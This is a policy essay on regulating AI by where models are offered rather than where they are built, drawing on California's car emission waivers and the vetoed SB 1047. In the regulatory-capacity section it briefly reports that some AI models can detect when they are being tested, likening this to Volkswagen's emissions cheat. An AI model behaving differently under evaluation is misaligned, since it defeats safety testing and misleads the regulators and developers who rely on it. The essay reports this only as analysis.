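# Regulating AI by where models are offered rather than where they are built

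## The claim that regulation hands the lead to foreign developers, and the reply

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make them by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips, and the most capable models come mostly from American and Chinese companies. Governments have begun to require these companies to test models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans, report accidents and keep a way of shutting models down.

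A development-based rule applies to building or training a model within the jurisdiction, while a market-access rule applies to whoever offers a model to users there, wherever it was built. Car emission standards are usually market-access rules, since imported cars have to meet the same limits as domestic ones.

The choice between regulating AI models by where they are offered and by where they are built bears on the handicap objection, which politicians and companies in the United States have raised for years. They say domestic rules slow American developers down while Chinese developers carry on, so the country that regulates gives up its lead.

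### The objection, premise by premise

Written out, the objection has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. The rule burdens domestic developers.
2. It does not burden their foreign rivals equally.
3. The burden is large enough to matter.
4. So the lead passes abroad.

Few people would dispute that a rule burdens the developers it covers. Testing takes staff and time, and even a company that would have tested its models anyway has to document the work and answer for it.

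Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, stated the premise about foreign rivals in November 2026. He said in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* that the outcome is obvious "if the United States companies put guardrails on and China does not". Fitzpatrick still wants Congress to act, and he wants an international agreement as well. He saw the same problem among American companies, which he said are asking for a law because none of them wants to take precautions alone and lose to a competitor that takes none. A national law addresses that worry among American companies, but the handicap objection is about competitors outside the law's reach.

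Good estimates of the size of the burden are scarce. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that the federal government would save about $600 billion through 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The figure also reflects how quickly Americans would adopt AI and does not measure how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones.

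The lead is better measured in time. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could lose the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months. If his figure is right, a duty that delayed each American model by two weeks would use up between a twentieth and a thirteenth of that lead, provided the delays did not accumulate from one model to the next. A nine-month halt to training would use up all of it if Chinese developers kept going. So the premise about size can be true of one rule and false of another, depending on how close the nearest rival is.

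### What "the lead" means

People who make the objection do not all have the same loss in mind. There are at least four versions.

The relocation version of the claim is that developers will move their offices, staff or computers to a place with lighter rules, which could be another state, such as Texas, rather than a foreign country. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made this argument in 2024, claiming that companies would leave California over SB 1047, a state safety bill, according to Brice's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (2024). President Trump has voiced a related worry about data centres, the buildings that house the chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he urged American communities not to shut data centres out, said that somebody outside the country would otherwise take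 them, and announced penalties for companies that build abroad. He seems to have been responding to local opposition to the buildings rather than to safety law.

In the home-market version of the claim, customers inside the regulating country turn to foreign models because these arrive sooner or cost less. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, naturally raise this fear, but recent statements of it are thin. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that Congress will scrutinize the hosting of Chinese open-weight models more closely, but the reason could as easily be security as market share.

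The handicap objection can also be made about third markets, meaning customers in countries that belong to neither side. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. This observation about Chinese strategy supports the objection only if American rules also make American models slower to arrive, or more expensive, in Jakarta or Nairobi.

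In the rival-state version of the claim, the country itself falls behind in technology or military power, and customers play no part. The White House and the leaders of Congress have pressed this version. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On the same day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reports that Johnson also warned lawmakers against smothering innovation, saying "We will lose the race to China", and that American AI companies have long said much the same about too much regulation.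 Sacks's figure of six to nine months also belongs to this version of the claim.

One of these versions can be true while another is false. An American company could keep all its customers even as the Chinese army acquired a stronger system. Another American company could move its head office to Dublin without changing the balance of power between the United States and China.

People who argue that regulation hands the lead to foreign developers do not oppose every rule. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, used the argument against a pause in AI development. "China's not going to stop," he said in October, in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Yet he supports making developers keep a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, as does the Democrat Ted Lieu, who also rejects a slowdown. Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, used the argument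 against state regulation. America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, she told MeriTalk's readers in June 2026, in support of a draft federal bill that would set one national standard for how developers build models. The White House had already asked Congress in March to stop states from regulating AI development, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

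Some industry requests are narrower still. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That is a complaint about duplicate duties, and whether it is sound doesn't depend on what China does, although Houchin combined it with the complaint about China in one sentence.

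### The reply from market access

Replies to the objection that regulation handicaps domestic developers can dispute different premises. Nick Maduros, who heads California's Government Operations Agency, disputes the size of the burden. In the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced proposals for stricter state rules, he says that safety and innovation are "two sides of the same coin".

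Fitzpatrick would prefer an agreement under which China binds its own developers, which would change the premise about foreign rivals. Trump moved some way towards this on November 20, 2026, when he announced that he and Xi Jinping, China's president, would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported no details. The day before, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

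The market-access reply also disputes the premise that regulation burdens only domestic developers, but it doesn't depend on agreement between jurisdictions. A single jurisdiction makes its duties a condition of selling there, so a Chinese developer that wants American customers has to run the same tests and file the same reports as an American one. An American developer that moves abroad still has those duties as long as it serves Americans. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, gave this reply in 2024 to the claim that developers would leave California, which he called a "tired argument". The reply grants that the rule burdens domestic developers and leaves open how heavy that burden is.

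### Where a law can take hold

A hypothetical developer, Larch, illustrates how the reply is supposed to work. Larch has its head office in Canada, trains its model in a rented data centre in Norway, and sells access to the finished model over the internet to users in Brazil. Each country has a different territorial link to Larch, meaning a connection that can make that country's law apply.

Because the chips are in Norway, the Norwegian government can send inspectors into the data centre and forbid a training run that breaks its rules. But Larch can avoid those rules by renting chips in Iceland next time, and they never applied to a rival that trains in Texas.

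Larch has its head office in Canada, so Canadian courts can give orders to its directors, and Canadian law can cover what it does in Norway as well as at home. Such a law does not bind a rival with its head office in Shenzhen, and Larch can escape it by moving its own head office.

Brazil can forbid Larch to serve Brazilian users unless the company meets Brazil's conditions, even though Larch has no office or chips there. It can impose the same conditions on Larch's rivals from Texas and Shenzhen. Larch can avoid the conditions only by giving up its Brazilian customers, which is called withdrawal.

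Real companies do split their operations this way. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Chinese AI developers have rented computing power on restricted American chips in data centres outside China, and that the US Commerce Department addressed this loophole with an interim rule in November 2026.

The handicap objection fits Norway's and Canada's laws well, because neither covers all of Larch's rivals. The closest US counterpart to Norway's law is a proposal to stop training, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, versions of which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above 10^25 computing operations until a new federal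 department had its staff and safety rules in place. Developers beyond the reach of American law would not be delayed. Boston 25 News reported in November on a lawsuit that raises the same difficulty. Four advocacy groups want a Californian court to stop five American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, from developing or deploying new models.

A market-access rule can regulate more than sales. It applies to developers who offer models in a given territory, but it can set requirements for any part of their work. Under the proposals that the Governor of California published in November 2026, independent testers would check models at every stage from training to deployment. A statute based on these proposals could still cover developers according to whether they have users in California. For now the proposals are only recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts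 an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Training, release, internal use and open weights

Besides a territorial link, a law needs a trigger, which is the act that brings a duty into force. The trigger could be a model's training, its release or its internal use. Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. US laws on frontier models generally define them as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model is released when its developer lets outsiders use it, for example through an app. Before release, or instead of it, the developer's own staff can use the model internally, for example to write code or help build its successor.

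Regulators may need separate powers over a model's development, internal use and deployment. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed in October 2026 that California's attorney general should be able to ask a court to suspend any of the three for a dangerous model, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

Open weights make it harder to determine who is offering a model. Many commercial developers keep their models' weights, or parameters, on machines they control, so every user's request comes to them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, and anyone can copy them and run the model. OpenAI told California, in the same round of proposals, that a developer cannot always switch off independent copies on other people's machines. If Larch published its weights, a hosting company in São Paulo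 could download them and sell the service to Brazilians without telling Larch, and Brazilian law would have to specify which of the two companies was offering the model.

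## California's car emission standards and the California effect

California has set its own emission standards for new cars since the 1960s. The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect after the state. It occurs when a large market's stricter standard spreads to other places because producers adopt it to keep access to that market. Cars are easier to regulate by where they are sold than open-weight models are, because nobody can copy a car for free and its seller is easy to find.

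### A national ban with one exception

California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government started a national programme, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. Congress authorised national standards in 1965. By 1967 several other states were preparing their own standards, and carmakers asked Congress for a single national one. James Quigley, an assistant secretary in the federal health department, had already warned senators that designing separately for Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania would drive a manufacturer mad. Erin Houchin has made much the same argument about fifty state AI laws.

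Congress sided with the carmakers and barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. California's members of Congress won an exception for any state that had adopted such standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. The Senate committee thought the industry could live with "only one potential variation", and supporters expected the rest of the country to learn from California's experiments.

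The first federal car emission standards came largely from California, according to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion by Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In 1988, California required on-board systems that diagnose emission faults, and Congress required them nationally two years later.

The exception works through a waiver. California writes a set of standards, determines that they protect public health at least as well as the federal ones when taken together, and asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban. The EPA has to agree unless it finds one of three faults:

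- California's determination is arbitrary.
- California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with a section of the Clean Air Act that, among other things, gives makers time to develop the technology.

The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and has refused one in full only once.

In 1977 Congress let other states use California's standards without a waiver of their own. Under the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, a state that does so must copy California's standards exactly, and both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. In 1990 Congress added that no copying state may force carmakers to build a "third vehicle" that differs from both the federal and California versions. Carmakers ended up with two standards, instead of the one they had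 wanted or the fifty-one they had feared.

By May 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board, estimated that states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new cars and other light vehicles registered in the United States, and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles.

### A duty on cars sold in the state

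The U.S. Code's *State standards* (2021) bars states from requiring an emissions approval before a new car's first retail sale, titling or registration. A waiver lifts that ban for California, so the state can set conditions when a car reaches its buyer. California's standard therefore applies to a car built in Michigan, Bavaria or Japan and sold in Los Angeles, but not to one built in California for sale in Texas.

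The state's most ambitious car rule also applied to sales, so a maker could not reduce its obligations by moving a plant. The rule required 35% of new cars sold in California to be electric in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

In 2009, two oil-industry groups told the EPA that companies would move American manufacturing overseas if the agency granted California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards. Moving a plant would not exempt its cars from a standard that applies when they are sold. But the groups were also fighting the regulation of greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act more generally, and a company can escape a limit on a factory's own emissions by building the factory abroad.

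### Vogel and the race to the bottom

Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) set out the California effect against a common fear about free trade, that governments competing for mobile businesses would each relax their rules until all had weak ones. People call this a race to the bottom, or the Delaware effect, after the small state where many American companies incorporate because they like its corporate law. A company can incorporate in Delaware and keep all its customers in New York, so New York's corporate law does little to constrain it.

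A company can avoid a market's product standards only by giving up its buyers there. Vogel found that trade had on balance strengthened environmental rules, though there were counterexamples, and he offered several reasons. Rich markets with strict standards, such as California and Germany, could make outsiders meet those standards. The governments of such markets also wrote their preferences into international agreements. And strict rules sometimes gave local companies an advantage, which led them to side with environmentalists. German carmakers, for instance, already built cleaner cars for the American market, and they had less to fear from strict European limits than French and Italian makers of small cars did.

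Scholars still dispute how common the California effect is, and the evidence for it across borders is limited to some sectors. AI rules based on where a model is built, unlike rules based on where it is offered, are open to the Delaware effect, because a developer can train its models elsewhere and keep its customers.

### Bradford's five conditions

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford identifies five conditions that let a single jurisdiction set standards for companies elsewhere: market size, regulatory capacity, strict standards, inelastic targets (ones that cannot move away) and non-divisibility. She was writing about the European Union, but the conditions also fit cars.

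Producers adapt to a market's rules when leaving the market would cost them more than complying. A carmaker that stopped selling in California and the states that follow its standards would lose about two-fifths of the American market for new cars. Other states' right to adopt California's standards therefore made those standards much harder for carmakers to refuse.

Whether an AI developer would leave a market to avoid its rules depends on the developer. An American company with most of its customers in the United States can hardly leave, but a Chinese company that earns its money at home can. A developer that gives its model weights away may have no American revenue to lose. California alone is a smaller market than the whole country, but other states can copy its AI laws without a federal waiver. They can also change the text, a problem carmakers never faced because Congress required states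 that copied California's car standards to keep them identical.

A government needs regulatory capacity, meaning the staff and expertise to write workable rules and enough power to detect and punish violations. The Volkswagen scandal shows how hard violations can be to detect. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the company's diesel cars on the road and found nitrogen oxide emissions far above the legal limit. The California Air Resources Board and the EPA investigated, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

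This condition holds less well for AI. Exhaust tests measure emissions in grams per mile, but researchers have no equally settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Developers have also reported that some models can detect when they are being tested, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. A regulator with neither its own experts nor access to the model would have to trust the developer's paperwork.

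The California effect requires a jurisdiction willing to set stricter rules than others, because a producer that already meets a tougher rule elsewhere has nothing to change. California's electric-car quota easily met this condition.

The condition also assumes that rules can be ranked from lax to strict, so that a product that passes the strictest passes them all. This isn't quite true even of cars, because a tighter limit on one pollutant could require a looser limit on another. Congress recognised this in 1977 and let California defend its standards as a package. Safety tests for AI models can probably be ranked, at least roughly. Rules about what a model may tell its users often can't, because governments want different things, and satisfying Chinese censors doesn't make a chatbot meet any European requirement.

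Bradford argues that consumers are less likely to move than capital is. People in Los Angeles won't move to Nevada to buy a dirtier car. They could in principle buy one there and drive it home, but states that follow California's standards also control registration. A federal court in New York said in 1993 that the only new cars dealers in the state could sell, or residents could register, were those certified in California.

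Most AI users also stay in one place, and a developer that serves them from its own machines usually knows roughly where they are. Some people will disguise their location, and a multinational company could buy access through a foreign subsidiary. Open weights leave a larger gap in enforcement, because a user can download the model once and run it at home, where nothing like car registration would check it.

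**Non-divisibility** means that making separate versions for separate markets costs more than applying the strictest standard everywhere. Cars are a poor example of it. Manufacturers could build either "federal cars" or "California cars", as Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* explains, and Congress designed the system around those two versions. Much of the spread of California's standards within the United States therefore came from other governments copying them, rather than from carmakers choosing to apply them everywhere.

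Carmakers sometimes chose the stricter standard. When the first Trump administration withdrew parts of a California waiver in 2019, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the state to keep reducing emissions. They had already paid to update their fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. So companies may keep meeting a stricter standard because going back would be expensive, even where they could make separate versions.

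Whether an AI rule has effects outside the state that adopts it depends largely on what the rule requires. Training a frontier model costs so much that few developers would train a second one for a single state, so a requirement that changes the training will affect users everywhere. A safety plan written for California also describes how the company operates when it serves Texas. But a developer can switch a content filter, an age check or a warning label on or off according to the user's location. It can also release a model elsewhere first while it finishes the tests required in one market. Forecasts of a Brussels effect for AI depend largely on how many requirements developers cannot confine to one market.

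### American and foreign carmakers

California's standards, as written, applied to foreign cars too, so the second premise of the handicap objection, that a rule spares foreign rivals, did not hold for them. Equal rules can still cost companies different amounts. California's first greenhouse gas standards covered large-volume manufacturers from the 2009 model year but smaller ones only from 2016, a delay that could benefit any maker with modest sales, foreign or American. AI laws with a computing threshold raise the same issue, because a rival that trains below the threshold has no duties under them, wherever it is based.

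Honda's CVCC (compound vortex controlled combustion) engine is the best-known case of a foreign company gaining from American emission rules. The case began in 1970, when Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models. The large American manufacturers said they could not comply in time and asked the EPA for another year.

Honda, which had only recently begun selling cars in the United States, announced in 1972 that its engine could meet the 1975 limits, and EPA tests confirmed this that year. The engine had a small extra chamber beside each cylinder. A spark lit a fuel-rich mixture there, and the flame spread into the main cylinder, where the mixture contained much more air. The extra air helped the fuel burn completely, and a lower peak temperature reduced nitrogen oxides. The engine didn't need a catalytic converter, which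 other makers fitted to clean the exhaust.

The original federal limits did not take effect on schedule. In April 1973 the EPA gave the industry its extra year and set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones for California:

| Limits for 1975 cars, grams per mile | Hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Original federal limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| Interim federal limit | 1.5 | 15 |
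| Interim limit in California | 0.9 | 9.0 |

Honda met a federal standard that the government then postponed. California's limits that year were tougher than those in the other states but looser on both pollutants than the ones Honda had shown it could meet.

The delay also kept the rules from shutting American companies out of their own market. Most of them fitted catalytic converters, and Ford licensed Honda's design. Honda's sales grew afterwards, but the 1973 oil crisis had made small, economical cars more attractive, so the effect of its low-emission design cannot be cleanly separated from that of the crisis. Honda was also preparing for limits at home, since Japan was planning standards modelled on the American ones.

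The CVCC is evidence against claims on both sides of the argument about AI. Honda had to meet the same limits as General Motors, which counts against the idea that strict rules at home must favour foreign companies by exempting them. But the case also shows that equal rules do not protect a domestic lead. If a Chinese developer found a cheaper way to pass American safety tests, a market-access rule could help it gain on its American rivals.

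In later disputes, a carmaker's nationality did not reliably predict whether it opposed California. Ford, Honda and the European carmakers sided with California over the 2019 withdrawal, while General Motors and Toyota sided with the Trump administration in court. Some of the most persistent opponents are not carmakers. The petroleum trade associations that joined the 2026 litigation told the court that California's waivers would reduce their members' fuel sales.

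### The revocation of 2025

California could regulate its car market only because the federal government permitted it, and in 2025 Congress took back part of that permission. It used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority and limits Senate debate, which prevents a filibuster. In February 2025 the EPA relabelled three of California's waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress. The waivers covered the electric-car quota, a similar requirement for trucks, and limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles.

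For decades the EPA had maintained that a waiver is an order, meaning a decision about one party's request, and therefore outside the 1996 law. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, and the Senate's parliamentarian both agreed. Both chambers voted to cancel the waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025. The 1996 law also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation, so even an EPA that supported the three waivers could not simply grant them again.

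California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that the EPA and Congress misused the 1996 law and violated the separation of powers. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In July, an appeals court ruled that three groups representing carmakers or dealers could join the case. As of late October, the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* listed no ruling on whether the revocations were lawful.

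California has done better in a second case. In June 2026 the EPA stopped treating four more waivers as orders, the oldest from 2009, and it did the same with another two in July. On September 2 Judge Howell granted the state a preliminary injunction that required the EPA to treat the four waivers as orders again, though she acknowledged that a court cannot stop Congress from voting. Later that month the House voted narrowly to revoke two waivers for maritime pollution rules, one of which lets California make large ships run on electricity while in port. The bills still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge* (2026).

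The administration has appealed the injunction, arguing that the judge intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups made a similar request to the appeals court in early November (Setty, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*). California has asked Howell's court to void the relabelling.

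California needs a federal waiver to set its own car emission standards because the Clean Air Act bans state standards for vehicles and engines. It doesn't need a waiver to regulate AI, and neither does a national government that sets conditions for its own market. Congress could still preempt California's AI laws, and the Constitution separately limits how far a state may burden trade with the rest of the country.

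## SB 1047, the vetoed California bill

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Unlike California's car standards, the bill did not depend on a sale in the state, and a developer's first duties applied before the model existed. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

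### Models and developers covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Wiener added the dollar figure while the bill was going through the legislature. He told a town hall that he was "not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing threshold every year, but it could have adjusted the dollar figure only for inflation.

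SB 1047 defined a developer as anyone who carried out the initial training of a covered model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company therefore became a developer by training a model, even if it never sold access to the model. The definition covered only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

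### Duties and their triggers

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and implement a written safety and security protocol. A shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, which left out copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and other sensitive passages, and show California's attorney general the full version on request.

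SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

The final text did not stop a developer from training once these protections were in place. An earlier version was stricter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. That version would have required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out dangerous abilities, and to hold off training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Industry groups called this a catch-22,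 since a developer has to train a model before testing it. The committee replied that a developer that could not rule out danger could still go ahead with safeguards.

The bill also set duties that a developer had to meet before releasing a model or letting its own staff use it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally beyond those three purposes. A laboratory whose staff used a new model to write software would have needed the assessment even if no outsider ever used the model.

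SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor once a year from 2026 and publish a redacted audit report. Developers would also have had 72 hours after learning of a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to report it to the attorney general. Both duties would have applied whether or not the model was on sale. A senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first release or internal use, and then every year while it remained in commercial or public use.

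The bill also covered companies that run computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, at which 10^26 operations would take about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to establish who the customer was, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years and be able to cut off the customer's access. The rental triggered these duties, regardless of where the customer planned to sell the model.

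The attorney general could seek penalties from developers of up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions had no such condition. Brice gives the penalties as $50,000 and $100,000, but in the final text those amounts applied to cluster operators and auditors.

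### No clause on offering models in California

None of these duties refers to offering a model to Californians, and the definition of a developer is not limited by location. The phrase "in the state" appears only once among the rules for developers, in the definition of critical infrastructure, where it refers to the location of the damage. A clause on federal contracts applies the developers' duties to the "development, use, or commercial or public release" of a covered model for any purpose outside those contracts.

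Read literally, SB 1047 would have covered a laboratory in Seoul that had never had a Californian customer. The common description of the bill as a rule on doing business in California is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a state generally needs a territorial link to a company to regulate it.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, drew the opposite inference. In a letter to Wiener about an earlier version of the bill, it pointed out that no clause required a developer to do business in California. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. On that reading, SB 1047 would have been a development-based rule with the same weakness as the Norwegian law in the Larch example.

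Announcements from Senator Scott Wiener's office give the firm's reading some support. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* presented a predecessor bill as a framework for safe development "within its borders", meaning California's. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, which announced SB 1047, also focused mainly on development, though it added that the attorney general could act if a developer's irresponsible behaviour severely harmed Californians. One more sentence in the bill's definition of a developer would have settled whether the firm's reading was correct.

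### A model trained in Norway and offered in California

Suppose that Newsom had signed the bill, and that Larch, the hypothetical Canadian developer that rents chips in Norway, had never served Californians. In January 2026 it starts training a model with $200 million worth of computing power. Its staff begin using the model to write software in May, and Californians can subscribe from September. If an offer to Californians is the territorial link, as Wiener held, the duties would have worked out like this:

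| Date | Duties falling due | What California could have enforced |
|---|---|---|
| January, before training | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, safety protocol; customer checks by the Norwegian data centre | Nothing at the time |
| May, before internal use | Risk assessment, safeguards | Nothing at the time |
| September, before release | Risk assessment, safeguards, no release if an unreasonable risk remains | All of these, if necessary with an injunction |
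| After release | Yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours, statements of compliance | All of these, while Larch serves Californians |

Larch would have escaped the January duties only temporarily. The shutdown capability had to cover the finished model as well as the training run, and the developer had to keep its protocol for as long as the model was available. In September, a court could plausibly have ordered Larch to put both in place, but that would have been too late if a thief had copied the weights in March.

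Punishing Larch for missing the January deadline would have been harder still. The attorney general would have had to show that the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, and that California's law applied to Larch before it had any Californian users. SB 1047's ban on release depended on how dangerous the model was, although the legislature could have made release in California conditional on the developer having followed a protocol since before training. A missing protocol would still have counted against Larch, because courts were to consider the protocol's quality when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

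The gap mostly affects newcomers. OpenAI already had Californian users, so on Wiener's reading it would have had to meet the January duties on time even if it trained its next model in Norway. Larch would have been in the same position with its second model, provided it kept its Californian subscribers. The bill would also have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability, so handing the training to a Norwegian subsidiary for that purpose would have been risky.

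### The dispute over leaving California

OpenAI's letter of August 21, 2024 was more careful than the press summaries of it. OpenAI (2024) itself predicted that the bill would lead "engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave the state. It quoted with approval a separate warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Californian who was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Lofgren had set out her opposition to the bill in a letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published.

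Most of OpenAI's letter was about who should regulate AI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks, and that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China.

Wiener replied that it did not matter where a company had its headquarters if it served Californians. He also complained that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. His complaint is roughly fair, because OpenAI's letter mentions the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but objects that this work belongs to the federal government.

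As more evidence that companies leave, Andreessen Horowitz named Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in other states. But all three still sold to Californians, so on Wiener's reading such moves would not have exempted them from the bill. The firm also cited Apple and Meta, which had announced that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. The point about relocation doesn't address these examples, because they involve withholding products from a market.

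Opponents also invoked China. Andreessen Horowitz ran a campaign website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The National Venture Capital Association warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill would restrict the businesses best placed to protect Californians from models developed outside the state's jurisdiction. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, on behalf of an industry coalition, contrasted developers in California with countries that might not follow the same rules. The association and the chamber both assumed that foreign developers would be free of the bill's duties, but Wiener said those duties would apply to any developer that served Californians.

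The California Chamber of Commerce raised a better concern, that customers renting computing clusters would leave American cloud providers to avoid the identity checks. A developer could have rented chips from a foreign operator with no business in California and still sold the finished model to Californians. Wiener's reply addresses the developer in that case, but not the American cloud provider that would have lost the contract.

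Brice reports that eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". They sided with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who expected the bill to hurt smaller developers most. The cost threshold protected most small companies from direct duties, but they could still lose access to the large models they built on.

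Some of the bill's defenders thought its burden on developers was modest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. In 2023, seven leading companies, including OpenAI, had promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

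Anthropic changed its position during the summer. It had objected to an earlier version that let the attorney general sue developers for negligence before any disaster had happened. According to Brice, after the August amendments it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the harm to the industry, although it still worried about broad enforcement and heavy reporting. Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill, and it thought the burden bearable. But it markets itself on safety, so other developers may have found the duties harder to accept.

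### What Wiener's reply answers

Wiener's reply is a good answer to the relocation version of the handicap objection if he read the bill correctly, but it fails if Andreessen Horowitz did. The final text left unclear which reading was right. On Wiener's reading, OpenAI's prediction about engineers is also much weaker, because an engineer who left for a company in Texas with Californian users would have worked under the same rules.

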